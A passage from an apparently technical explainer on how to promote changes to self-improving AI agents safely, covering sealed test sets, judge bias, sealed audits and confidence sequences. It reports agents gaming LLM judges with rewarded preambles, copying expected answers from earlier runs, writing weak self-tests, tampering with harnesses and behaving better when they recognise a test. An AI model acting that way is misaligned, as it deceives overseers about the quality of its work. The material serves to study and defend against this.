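| Elite | 89 / 429 | 6.72 | 59 / 410 | 6.85 |
| Niche-elite | 71 / 370 | 6.46 | 44 / 373 | 6.37 |
| PACE-style | 4 / 193 | 6.45 | 3 / 243 | 7.23 |
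| Bonferroni-style | 0 / 38 | 2.35 | 0 / 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 / 97 | 7.02 | 0 / 177 | 7.19 |

REUSE made no false promotions, and its final result matched the best of the rules that made dozens. The Bonferroni-style rule also made no false promotions, but with 2,000 examples it was so strict that 10 of its 30 runs never promoted anything. With 10,000 examples, its final result was almost as good as REUSE's.

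Much of the advantage probably came from screening rather than from counting histories. REUSE was the only rule that screened candidates on the 20,000 development examples before opening the reused set. In ten further runs with 2,000 examples, it consulted that set only about four times per run, and only those occasions counted as rounds in its formula. Sun and colleagues also tried a version that consulted the set in all 200 rounds. It made no false promotions, but it promoted only 1.0 candidate per run with 2,000 examples and 3.3 with 10,000, compared with 1.3 and 6.5 for the Bonferroni-style rule. An operator who wants to keep a sealed set useful should therefore screen candidates strictly on development data and open the set rarely.

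The final test is still needed after screening. With the development set cut to 500 examples and a looser screen, REUSE rejected all nine worthless or harmful candidates that reached the test and made 47 promotions, none of them false. Without the test, the same search made six false promotions in ten runs.

Four of the 30 runs raised the average gain to 7.02 points. They gained between 9.7 and 10.8 points, more than any run under the other rules, while the remaining 26 averaged about 6.5.

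These experiments used one classification task, with a small model proposing the changes, so they don't show how the rules would compare on a customer-support agent. Thirty runs without a false promotion are also compatible with a true rate of nearly 10% of runs, so support for the 5% guarantee has to come from the proof. The count of false promotions is also an estimate. If two versions disagree on 2% of examples, the difference measured on 50,000 examples has a standard error of about 0.06 points, and a change with no effect has roughly an even chance of being counted as a real improvement.

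### Fresh tasks and redrawn tasks

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, also fix one error budget for the whole search but, like Lonkar, ask for fresh tasks at every attempt. In one version of the rule, the k-th attempt gets α/[k(k + 1)] from a total budget of α. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful, and the statistical version accepts a test result in place of a proof.

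At the tenth attempt, the share is 0.05/110, or about 1 in 2,200. This is far larger than REUSE's one in a million, because fresh tasks remove the need to count histories. By the same normal approximation, the support agent would need about 1,100 tasks at that attempt for an even chance of promotion. Each of the nine earlier attempts would also need new tasks, for a total of about 8,400, whereas a single reused set of 2,400 could serve all ten rounds. With fresh tasks, though, the shop's engineers could read every transcript after each test and learn from it.

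Giving each successive attempt a smaller share of the 5% error level makes small improvements hard to detect, even with fresh data. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues that allowed at most 512 observations, their test accepted one modest improvement 28.7% of the time at the full 5% level, but only 4.6% at the tenth attempt. A better test would have raised the tenth-attempt figure, but to no more than 14.6%.

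In their simulations of four synthetic settings, testing each candidate at the 5% level led to at least one false promotion in 3.35% to 3.95% of runs, and the fixed budget reduced this to between 0.15% and 0.20%. Nearly all the false promotions it prevented were of changes with no effect. The fixed budget also rejected some useful changes, and the final systems performed worse in all four settings. An operator who wants to avoid harmful promotions but accepts neutral ones may find the fixed budget too strict.

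Operators can also reuse data by drawing a new random sample from a fixed pool for each test. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier and tested two successive changes, each on 25,000 random draws from the same pool of 49,968 images. The first change raised accuracy by 11.9 points, and they adopted it. The second had gained 0.4 points on development data but lost 0.02 points on the draws, so they kept the first. The test's error rate holds for the pool even if some images are drawn again. But the test doesn't establish that a change would also help on images outside the pool, because a candidate tailored to the pool's images could be truly better on them and worse on all others.

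*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) tries to correct for this with a method called TRUST, which raises the pass mark according to how likely the next task is to have been used before. The operator has to assume a limit on how far reuse can inflate a score, and the guarantee fails if that limit is too low. In the main experiments, the limit was equivalent to 2 points. Gao and colleagues leave open how to find the right limit from data.

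TRUST also aims for a weaker guarantee than REUSE, limiting the expected proportion of accepted changes that are worse by more than a chosen margin. The experiments set the limit at 30% and the margin at 10 points. On question-answering and programming tasks with a pool of 200 examples, an average of 2.8% of the changes TRUST accepted brought no improvement, compared with 45.6% for a rule that accepted any higher score. Two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted only three changes between them in all the runs, which shows that a strict lifetime guarantee can stop nearly all progress with pools that small.

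### How much reuse overfits in practice

In practice, reusing a benchmark has often done less harm than worst-case calculations suggest. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) collected new test images for two benchmarks that researchers had used for years. The models scored lower on the new images, but those that had done better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) examined more than a hundred competitions and found little sign of serious overfitting.

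*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) suggests that successful strategies overfit little because they are simple enough to describe briefly. In the paper's experiments, one AI agent searched for good models with repeated access to a validation set. A fresh agent then received the training data and a very short prompt, and tried to match the first agent's performance. When the researchers deliberately made the first agent overfit, short prompts were no longer enough to reproduce its results.

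This follows from the same kind of counting that REUSE uses. Descriptions of 20 binary digits can specify only about a million strategies. If a test set is large enough to evaluate a million fixed strategies at once, it is also large enough to evaluate whichever of them the search finds, however often the search used the set. A strategy that exploits hundreds of accidents in the test set generally needs a much longer description.

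This evidence is reassuring about whether years of work on a benchmark have produced better models, or which of two very different models is stronger. It is much less reassuring about whether to promote a single small change. In the Covertype experiment, the best-of-eight rule reused a set of 2,000 examples. That set overstated the final system's total gain by only 0.43 points out of about 7, yet 19% of the rule's promotions were false. Large improvements made up most of the total gain, and the useless changes hardly affected it.

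It is also less reassuring when the set is small, when the proposer sees detailed results, or when an automated search can submit thousands of candidates. Overfitting was mild in past competitions, but the entrants were mostly trying to build good models. An AI agent rewarded for passing the test might behave more like Feng and colleagues' hostile developer.

### When to retire a set

A reused set wears out gradually, because the smallest improvement it can detect keeps growing. Sun and colleagues give an approximate formula for that improvement under REUSE:

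smallest detectable gain = √(2d ln(2/δ) / n)

In this formula, d is the share of tasks on which the two versions disagree, and n is the number of tasks. For the support agent, with d = 9% and n = 1,000, the formula gives 3.0 points at round 1 and 5.1 points at round 10 after two promotions. The formula is somewhat more cautious than the normal approximation used earlier. If the shop's engineers typically produce gains of 3 points, the set is no longer much use to them by round 10, although its guarantee still holds.

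When the shop replaces the set, the new tasks haven't influenced any earlier decision, so the count of histories can restart at one. The error budget can't restart, as Wu and colleagues point out, so the shop should reserve part of it for later sets before opening the first. If the shop gives 2.5% to each of two sets, the first needs about 2,500 tasks instead of 2,400 at round 10 after two promotions, while the second needs only about 750 at its first round. Replacing the set can therefore take fewer tasks than enlarging it.

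These calculations lead to some practical rules for the operator:

- Before opening the set, decide how many times to use it and what share of the error budget it may spend.
- Count failed and abandoned tests as uses.
- Retire the set once its smallest detectable gain exceeds the gains that the engineers can realistically produce.
- Retire it immediately if the people or programs proposing changes learn anything beyond the permitted verdicts, such as a score or a failed task.
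- Start collecting the replacement early, so that a shortage of tasks doesn't become a reason to keep using a worn-out set.

Once the operator has retired the set, the engineers can read its tasks, including the failures that the operator had to keep secret.

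## When the scorer is wrong or can be influenced

A sealed set stops engineers from fitting a candidate to particular tasks, but its results still depend on the scorer, which decides whether a reply solved the customer's problem. The scorer might be a program that checks whether a refund went through, a person with a list of criteria, or another language model. If the scorer rewards the wrong thing, a candidate can score higher on fresh tasks without helping customers any more than the incumbent does.

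### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

A paired comparison subtracts one version's score from the other's, so an error that inflates both scores equally disappears. Chen and colleagues work this out formally. If b is the amount by which a scorer overstates a version's average performance, then on average

measured improvement = Δ + b(candidate) − b(incumbent)

A judge that adds 5 points to every version's score would report 85% for the support agent's incumbent and 88% for the candidate, and the difference would still be 3 points. But the inflated scores would mislead an operator who had promised that the agent solves at least 85% of tasks, because the true rates are 80% and 83%.

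A more realistic judge passes a fixed share of bad replies, say one in five, whichever version wrote them. If the incumbent fails 20% of tasks and the candidate fails 17%, they score 84% and 86.4%. The measured gain shrinks from 3 points to 2.4, so the shop needs more tasks to detect it, but the better version still scores higher.

The comparison goes wrong when the judge is more lenient with one version's failures than with the other's. For example, a candidate might solve 79% of tasks, against the incumbent's 80%, but apologise warmly and at length. If the judge passes 40% of the candidate's failures and 10% of the incumbent's more abrupt ones, the candidate scores 87.4% and the incumbent 82%. The candidate then appears 5.4 points better, although it is 1 point worse. Testing on more sealed tasks would make the shop more confident in this wrong result.

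*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case from a contract-review system. One language model, the optimizer, repeatedly rewrote the reviewing agent's prompt, and another judged the agent's explanations. The optimizer eventually wrote a prompt that made the agent open every explanation with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge rewarded. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects didn't change. This is one engineer's field report, and most of the test suites had fewer than 20 cases, but a rise of that size is hard to attribute to chance.

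Switching to another judge helps only if the new one doesn't share the bias. Chen and colleagues multiply the bias terms by a coefficient λ, which is 1 for the same judge used in the same way and 0 for a scorer whose errors are unrelated. In the apology example, a new judge with a λ of 0.5 would still show a gain of 2.2 points. In one experiment Chen and colleagues cite, judges from other model families accepted the same wrong answers as the original judge. To estimate λ, an operator needs a scorer without the bias, such as a program that checks the result directly or a panel of experts whose agreement has been measured.

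In Wahi's tests, four rounds of adding stricter definitions and extra rules to the judge's instructions never raised its exact agreement with reference scores above the original 46.3%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. That is a gain of only five code repositories out of 54, and another model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54.

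The scorer also includes the code and labels around the judge. In one of Wahi's early prototypes, the optimizer replaced a judge's list of criteria with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so the scoring code filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because human scores clustered near the middle, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program promoted the empty prompt. Another time, a data-loading bug labelled contracts without required tax clauses as compliant, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt to match those labels.

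### Agents that write their own tests

An agent with enough access can affect its score more directly. Some of Wahi's agents found files from earlier runs and copied the expected answers, scoring 47 out of 47. Without access to those files, the same agent scored 68.1%. The perfect score revealed the copying because one of the 47 cases was faulty, and no honest analysis could produce its expected answer. Wahi now includes such cases on purpose.

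This kind of damage can build up in a self-improving agent because later rounds inherit the altered code (*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, 2026). *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) conjectures that a capable agent could also weaken an evaluation without changing the evaluation's code, by producing work that is harder to assess.

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write programs to play five Atari games. The models were openly allowed to write their own tests. Over ten rounds, each model revised its program and the tests it used to check it. The researchers then measured the final programs in hidden games with altered conditions, such as controls that sometimes repeat the previous move.

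All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, yet 15 of them played worse than random. Six of the 15 were Pong programs that lost every point, which is only slightly worse than the random average of −20.7. These figures describe finished programs, so they don't show what share of bad changes the tests approved. But in one run, a Breakout program reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its score on its own tests stayed close to 1.

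Stricter rules for the tests didn't fix this. Guo and colleagues tried forbidding the model to weaken its tests, and separately required each candidate to beat a trivial program. For four of the six models compared on Breakout, each rule led to lower final scores than having no rule. A model can make its tests harder and still leave out the situations where its program fails.

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any gate that relies only on evidence the agent can see. Let T be the largest difference between the probabilities that good and bad candidates produce the same piece of evidence. Then

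false-rejection rate + false-acceptance rate ≥ 1 − T

If T is 0.2, the two rates add up to at least 80%, so at least one is 40% or more. The limit is weak when an agent's own tests separate good changes from bad ones.

### Gates outside the agent's control

To supply independent evidence, Guo and colleagues built SEAL (Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop). The agent keeps its own tests for debugging, but the program that runs the loop also plays the incumbent and the candidate on a fixed set of hidden games. It accepts the candidate if

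candidate's score ≥ incumbent's score − allowed loss

The allowed loss is a fixed minimum or a set fraction of the incumbent's score, whichever is larger. The agent learns only whether the candidate passed. After a rejection, the loop restores both the old program and the old tests. Because the rule tolerates small losses, a pass shows only that the candidate isn't clearly worse, which is weaker evidence than a promotion normally needs.

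In the main Breakout comparison, all six models finished with higher average scores under SEAL than without a gate, but some conditions allowed more proposals than others. A smaller comparison allowed the same number in every condition and included a gate that used the agent's own tests and could restore the old version. The table gives the final scores in the hidden evaluation.

| Model | No gate | Gate using own tests | SEAL |
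|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.9 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| Average | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the option to refuse a change and keep the old version, which alone raised the average by 6.2 points, even when the agent wrote its own tests. The hidden audit added another 1.5 points, but that figure is uncertain because it comes from only four models and one game.

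Keeping the audit scores secret from agents also seems to matter. When Guo and colleagues showed agents the scores, the average result was lower for five of the six models and unchanged for the other. The largest drop was from 35.1 to 12.7, although the three runs behind the higher figure varied widely. The audit also made errors. In one run it accepted a program that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the final evaluation score from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected the next 19 candidates, so the worse program stayed in place.

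*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes an acceptance gate that the improving system can't edit. The gate accepts a change only if externally checked accuracy strictly rises and the change passes adversarial testing. It doesn't use the model's stated confidence, doesn't rely only on old tests, and keeps every accepted change reversible in one step. Soni checked these rules on all 72 possible combinations of gate inputs and confirmed that the checker caught five deliberately broken versions.

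In a trial with a small model, the gate accepted a change that raised accuracy on held-out tasks from 20% to 70%. It rejected a planted candidate that raised only the model's confidence, and another that lowered accuracy. Soni designed and graded the trial, which was run once. The check of the 72 combinations shows that the gate follows its rules when its inputs are correct. If the external check of accuracy is wrong, the gate will make a wrong decision even though it follows those rules.

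### Does a sealed audit defeat Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, argue that a sealed audit can reduce this problem. They reward a learning agent whenever its loss (a measure of prediction error) on a fixed audit falls, and penalise it whenever the loss rises. The changes in between cancel, so the total reward depends only on the loss of the first and last versions.

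An agent that is rewarded for gains but not penalized for losses could collect reward indefinitely by repeatedly getting worse and then better. In Mittal and Gupta's experiments, such an agent collected 1.42 units of reward while its net progress was slightly negative.

A real audit has a limited number of examples, so its loss differs from the loss over the whole population. Let G be the largest such difference for any model the agent could reach. The audit can make the first version look worse by up to G and the last look better by up to G, which gives

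apparent improvement ≤ true improvement + 2G

This bound depends on the number of reachable models, which affects G, but not on the number of rounds. In the earlier example of 15 yes-or-no tests, the developer could reach 32,767 candidates. With 1,000 tasks, 95% confidence and failure rate as the loss, the standard formula for G gives a 2G of about 17 percentage points. The bound therefore doesn't rule out an apparent gain of that size from a worthless candidate.

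The bound is even less informative when the agent sees exact scores. Mittal and Gupta let an attacker query a 200-example audit 8,000 times. In all 20 runs, the apparent gain exceeded the true gain by more than the calculated limit of 1.64, with an average excess of 3.24. Rounding the scores, or releasing only one score at the end, reduced the excess to zero.

Even where the bound is tight, the theorem guarantees "true improvement" only on the audit's own loss. If that loss favours long apologies, a candidate may count as improved because it writes longer ones. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that their result doesn't certify that the audit captures everything an operator cares about. Their method resists overfitting to the audit's examples, which is one form of Goodhart's law, but it doesn't protect against a wrong measure.

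### Measuring the scorer's error

Lonkar addresses a wrong measure by calibrating the everyday scorer against a more trusted reference procedure, such as a program that checks results directly or people who don't know which version wrote each reply. The operator scores both versions with both methods on a second, independent sample. For each task, the excess is the everyday scorer's difference between the versions minus the reference procedure's difference. With n test cases, m calibration cases, and error shares e and c, the lower bound on the real gain is

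average measured gain − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − [average excess + √(8 ln(1/c) / m)]

The part in square brackets is an upper bound on how much the everyday scorer overstates the gain. The excess can range from −2 to 2, twice as wide as the range for a difference in scores. Because the number of cases needed grows with the square of the range, the number inside the square root is four times as large, 8 instead of 2.

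In the apology example, the judge overstates the gain by an average of 6.4 points, so subtracting 6.4 from the judge's figure of 5.4 gives the correct −1. The operator has to repeat the calibration for every candidate, because a change in style can alter the judge's error.

Lonkar's simulated series of ten candidates also covered scorers that overstate gains. Each candidate had a 50% chance of being harmful, defined as 10 points worse than the incumbent, and the required gain was 5 points. When the scorer overstated every gain by 25 points, the uncalibrated rule accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 series, while the calibrated rule never accepted one. About three of the 3,000 series would contain no harmful candidate by chance, so the uncalibrated rule probably failed in every series that had one.

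Whether the rules accept a harmful candidate depends on the size of the scorer's bias. With a bias of 10 points, a harmful candidate appeared to change nothing, and both rules rejected it every time. Calibration also requires a calibration sample that resembles the test sample. When the scorer overstated gains by 25 points in the test sample but only 5 in the calibration sample, the calibrated rule accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 series, even with 100,000 cases in each sample.

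Calibration in this form takes a very large number of cases. Suppose the true gain is 3 points above the required minimum, the operator has two measures and a 5% error budget, and the margin is split evenly between testing and calibration. For the first candidate, Lonkar's condition requires about 174,000 test cases and 694,000 calibration cases per measure. The condition guarantees a high chance of passing in the worst case, so fewer cases would often be enough.

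An operator who could score 694,000 cases with the reference procedure wouldn't need the everyday scorer, because a direct test on reference scores would take only about 43,000 cases by the same inequality and at the same error share. Calibration can still save work if the two scorers nearly always agree and the operator uses a bound that accounts for this. For the support agent, whose versions disagree on 9% of tasks, the judge would have to get the comparison wrong on far fewer than 9% of tasks. Otherwise, the shop should have people score a smaller sealed set directly.

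### Candidates that can tell a test from real use

Even a perfect scorer measures only what the candidate does during the test. Sealed confirmation assumes that the candidate would behave the same way with customers, but a language model that can recognise a test might not. It could recognise one from ordinary details, such as order numbers that match no real order or conversations that always end after three messages.

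Suppose the incumbent follows the refund policy in 97% of its replies, whether or not a conversation looks like a test. The candidate follows it in 99% when the conversation looks like a test and in 95% otherwise. The sealed set would show a gain of 2 points, while compliance in customer conversations would fall by 2 points. Calibration wouldn't reveal the problem, because the everyday scorer and the reference procedure would both score the same well-behaved replies.

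This can happen without any intent to deceive. If development tasks share a feature that real messages lack, an optimizer may select a prompt that works well only when that feature is present. Sealed tasks made in the same way would also have the feature, so the prompt would pass.

An operator can look for this before deployment by running the candidate on two copies of each task, one with the suspected clues and one without. A clear difference in behaviour would be a reason not to promote the candidate. Finding no difference would rule out only the clues the operator thought to remove, so every offline confirmation leaves some doubt about how the candidate will behave in real use.

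## Checking evidence repeatedly with confidence sequences

The sign test on the shop's 1,000 sealed tasks is valid if the operator looks at the result once, at the end. In practice, scores arrive in batches and people look at them as they come in. If the candidate is ahead after 300 tasks, someone will suggest promoting it immediately and skipping the other 700. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only for one look, at a sample size chosen beforehand. An operator who checks it after every batch and stops at the first good result will be wrong far more often than the stated 5%.

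### How often repeated checks go wrong

In *Anytime-valid inference for continuous monitoring*, Nguyen (2026) simulated experiments comparing two identical groups, so any significant difference was a false positive. The simulated team tested at the 5% level after each batch and stopped at the first significant result. With one look at the end, the false positive rate was 5%. With 20 looks it was about 15 to 20%, and with 100 looks it could exceed 25%. Each rate comes from only 500 simulated experiments, and the last two seem a little low. A direct calculation for normally distributed scores and evenly spaced looks gives about 25% for 20 looks and 37% for 100.

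Suppose the shop scores 2,000 tasks in 20 batches, checks an ordinary 95% confidence interval after each batch, and stops as soon as the interval excludes zero. If the candidate performs the same as the current system, the interval will still exclude zero at some point about one time in four. Half of these errors favour the candidate, so the shop would promote about one in eight such candidates. If it checked only once, after all 2,000 tasks, it would promote one in 40.

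Each additional check of an ordinary 95% interval adds to the chance of an error. The interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the observed lead. Even if a candidate has no real advantage, its observed lead varies by chance, and in a test that never ends it is certain to be more than two standard errors from zero at some point. The same is true of three standard errors, or any other fixed number, although the wait is much longer. An interval that must stay valid under unlimited checking therefore needs a margin that starts wider and shrinks more slowly than the ordinary one.

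### Turning evidence into a bet

One way to build such a margin starts with a gambling game. The shop begins with a wealth of 1 and bets on the candidate at every discordant task, staking a fraction λ of whatever it has. A win for the candidate multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ, a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ, and a tie leaves it alone. If the two versions are equally good, wins and losses are equally likely, and the average multiplier is

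½(1 + λ) + ½(1 − λ) = 1

The bet is fair, so the expected wealth after the next task equals the current wealth. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. The wealth can't go below zero, because the shop never stakes more than it has. If the candidate is worse than the incumbent, the wealth shrinks on average.

Ville's inequality limits how often a player gets rich in such a game:

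P(wealth ever reaches 1/a) ≤ a

With a = 5%, the wealth of a worthless candidate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. To see why, suppose the shop stops betting as soon as its wealth reaches 20 or the tasks run out. No stopping rule can make a fair game profitable on average, so the expected wealth then is at most 1. If the wealth reached 20 more than 5% of the time, those cases alone would raise the average above 20 × 0.05 = 1.

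The wealth is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the hypothesis is true. The shop can check it after every task and promote the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

The wealth after the support agent's 60 wins and 30 losses depends heavily on λ. The table also shows roughly how many tasks the wealth would take to reach 20 at its average growth rate.

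| λ | Share of disagreements the bet suits best | Wealth after 60 wins, 30 losses | Tasks to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 13 | about 1,170 |
| 1/3 | 67% | 164 | about 590 |
| 1/2 | 75% | 34 | about 850 |
| 0.9 | 95% | almost zero | never |

Each λ amounts to a guess about how often the candidate wins when the two versions disagree. λ = 1/3 corresponds to a guess of two-thirds. Its multipliers, 4/3 for a win and 2/3 for a loss, are the probabilities of those outcomes under that guess divided by one-half, their probability if the versions are equally good. Wealth grows fastest with this bet because two-thirds is the support agent's true share. With λ = 0.9, each loss removes 90% of the wealth, so 30 losses leave the player with almost nothing even after 60 wins.

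The operator must choose λ before seeing the tasks it applies to. Picking 1/3 after seeing 60 wins and 30 losses would make the evidence invalid, because the bet would be fitted to known results. The operator can update λ during the test, using only earlier tasks, or divide the starting wealth between several values. Putting half on 1/3 and half on 1/2 at the start would leave the shop with about 99 after the same results, which is valid evidence and well above 20.

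The growth rates don't account for chance variation. By a normal approximation with λ = 1/3, the wealth of a candidate with a true 3-point gain reaches 20 within 1,000 tasks about 85% of the time, and the test uses roughly 540 tasks on average. A single-look test with the same chance of success would need about 720 tasks every time. For worthless candidates, though, the sequential test usually uses more tasks than the single-look test, because their wealth seldom reaches 20 and the shop scores all 1,000 tasks unless it has another reason to stop.

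### From bets to a confidence sequence

The wealth is evidence that the candidate is better, but it doesn't show by how much. For that, the shop can run a separate bet against every possible size of improvement. Let z be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. For a possible improvement m, each task multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(z − m)

If m is the true improvement, this bet is fair. Setting m to zero gives the original game. The shop discards a value of m once the wealth of the bet against it reaches 20, and the values remaining after each task form a confidence sequence. The shop discards the true value only if the wealth of the fair bet against it reaches 20, which happens at most 5% of the time.

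After all 1,000 tasks with λ = 1/3, the wealth is 164 against an improvement of zero, about 31 against half a point, and about 6 against a full point. The shop can rule out any improvement below about 0.6 points. The single-look normal approximation gave a lower bound of 1.4 points from the same data, so allowing the shop to look at any time lowered the bound by 0.8 points.

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) locates the difference between the two kinds of interval in the position of the words "for all":

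- ordinary interval: for all n, P(interval after n tasks contains Δ) ≥ 95%
- confidence sequence: P(for all n, interval after n tasks contains Δ) ≥ 95%

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at any one sample size, but the chance that at least one interval misses it grows as more sample sizes are checked. A 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every sample size simultaneously.

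Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, developed sequences that shrink towards zero width and hold in finite samples for many kinds of data. One explicit formula, which Nguyen adapts from their work, comes from spreading the starting wealth over many bet sizes at once:

half-width = σ √[ 2(nρ² + 1) / (n²ρ²) × ln( √(nρ² + 1) / a ) ]

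Here σ is the standard deviation of the score differences, a is the error level, and ρ sets the sample size at which the sequence is tightest relative to an ordinary interval. For the support agent σ is about 0.3, and ρ = 0.09 suits a test of about 1,000 tasks. The table gives half-widths in percentage points.

| Tasks | Ordinary 95% interval | 95% confidence sequence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9 | 11.4 | 1.96 |
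| 500 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 1.57 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.66 |

With the observed lead of 3 points, the confidence sequence runs from 0.1 to 5.9 after 1,000 tasks, barely excluding zero. The ordinary interval runs from 1.1 to 4.9. Nguyen says the sequence is 20 to 40% wider than the ordinary interval by the planned end of a test, but that seems optimistic, since with this formula it is always at least about 55% wider at the 95% level.

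The operator has to fix ρ in advance, and a poor choice can widen the interval. If the shop had tuned the sequence for 10,000 tasks, the half-width after 1,000 would be 3.6 points, and the interval would still include zero.

The shop also has to estimate σ = 0.3 from the data. This makes the sequence asymptotic, so it relies on large samples, as the normal approximation does, and is not very reliable after only 50 tasks. An exact version for scores between −1 and 1 sets σ to 1, which increases the half-width after 1,000 tasks to 9.6 points. The betting version is also exact, and it did much better because ties barely affect it.

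If customers' questions change during the test, the sequence describes the average improvement over the tasks so far, which may differ from the current improvement.

### When the operator can plan the looks

Clinical trials usually handle repeated looks at the data with a group-sequential design. Statisticians decide beforehand how many times they will look and calculate a threshold for each look so that the total error rate is 5%. A test limited to five looks has far fewer chances of error than one with unlimited looks, so it can use a narrower interval.

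Two classic designs divide the error differently. Pocock's design uses the same pass mark at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's requires very strong evidence at the early looks and, with five looks, leaves most of the error for the last two. The table compares the half-widths after 1,000 tasks, when the support agent leads by 3 points.

| Method | Standard errors | Half-width | Lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
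| One look | 1.96 | 1.85 points | 1.15 |
| O'Brien–Fleming, five looks | 2.04 | 1.93 | 1.07 |
| Pocock, five looks | 2.41 | 2.28 | 0.72 |
| Confidence sequence | 3.04 | 2.87 | 0.13 |

O'Brien and Fleming's design has almost as much power at the final look as a test that looks only once. An operator who knows the test will end at 1,000 tasks and can wait 200 tasks between looks should probably use it. Nguyen gives similar advice for experiments with a firm deadline.

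The plan also limits the operator. Alpha-spending functions allow the dates of the looks to move, but the maximum sample still has to be fixed in advance. If the support agent narrowly misses the threshold at 1,000 tasks, the operator can't add another 500, because the design has already used all of its allowed error. With a confidence sequence, the operator can keep adding tasks. That freedom is worth the tradeoff when live traffic arrives at an unpredictable rate, or when people will watch a dashboard regardless of the plan.

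### Stopping for benefit, harm or futility

An operator may want to end a test early because the candidate is clearly better, because it is clearly worse, or because it no longer has a realistic chance of passing. A mistake has different consequences in each case, so each kind of stop needs its own boundary.

The boundary described so far is the one for benefit. Promotion requires a wealth of 20, or more if the operator wants a lower error rate. If the tasks arrive in random order and the shop stops after 480, the other 520 stay sealed, and the next candidate can start on those.

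To detect harm, the shop runs the bet in reverse, so that each loss for the candidate multiplies a second pot of wealth by 1 + λ and each win multiplies it by 1 − λ. Wrongly discarding a candidate that is no worse than the incumbent is a smaller problem than a false promotion, so the shop might accept a 10% error rate and stop at a wealth of 10. If the candidate were 3 points worse, this pot would reach 10 after about 450 tasks at its average rate of growth. The shop can place similar bets against the claim that any loss on a protected measure is within the margin.

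Stopping for futility can't cause a false promotion, because it always keeps the incumbent, so the operator may do it at any time, even without a plan. The risk is giving up on a real improvement. With λ = 1/3, Ville's inequality also limits that risk. If the candidate truly wins two-thirds of disagreements, the inverse of the wealth is a fair bet, so the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to 1/20.

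So the shop could give up when wealth falls to 0.05. A worthless candidate's wealth, falling at its average rate, would reach that level after about 570 tasks. Stopping there avoids much of the extra testing that bad candidates need under a sequential method. For example, 27 wins and 27 losses after 600 tasks leave a wealth of 0.04. A test with an upper and a lower boundary of this kind is a sequential probability ratio test, an older method that Howard and colleagues' confidence sequences generalise.

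Some group-sequential designs lower the threshold for declaring a benefit on the assumption that the test will stop if it crosses the futility boundary. If the operator continues past that boundary, the 5% guarantee no longer holds.

### PACE on small self-evolving agents

ZayxShawn built PACE from the bet described above, with λ = 1/2 and a pass mark of 20. If the evaluation tasks run out before the wealth reaches 20, PACE rejects the candidate.

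The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, mainly on grade-school mathematics problems. In each round, another language model proposed one change to the agent's prompt. Every decision used the same 40 development tasks. ZayxShawn measured the results on 120 separate tasks and called a change false if accuracy on those tasks didn't rise.

In one setting, the agent started with a deliberately harmful instruction, so the proposer could find a large improvement by removing it. In the other, no improvement was planted, and the agent's answers varied at random between attempts. The table gives the number of changes accepted per run, the percentage of those that were false, and the final change in accuracy. It covers five runs per model in the first setting and three in the second.

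| Setting | Model | Keep-if-higher: accepted, false | Accuracy | PACE: accepted, false | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted improvement | 1.5B | 3.4, 42% | +57 points | 1.0, 0% | +57 points |
| Planted improvement | 3B | 3.0, 30% | +54 | 1.0, 0% | +74 |
| None planted | 0.5B | 20.7, 82% | −5 | 0.3, 33% | 0 |
| None planted | 1.5B | 15.3, 72% | −3 | 0.3, 33% | −1 |
| None planted | 3B | 13.3, 100% | 0 | 0.0, none | 0 |

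Under the keep-if-higher rule, an agent changed itself 13 to 21 times in a run for no benefit. PACE prevented almost all of these changes. It also needed fewer evaluations. With the 1.5B model and a planted improvement, PACE scored 1,712 problems, about 18% fewer than the 2,080 scored under keep-if-higher. The 33% figures are averages over three runs. In each of those rows, PACE apparently accepted only one change across the three runs, and that change was false.

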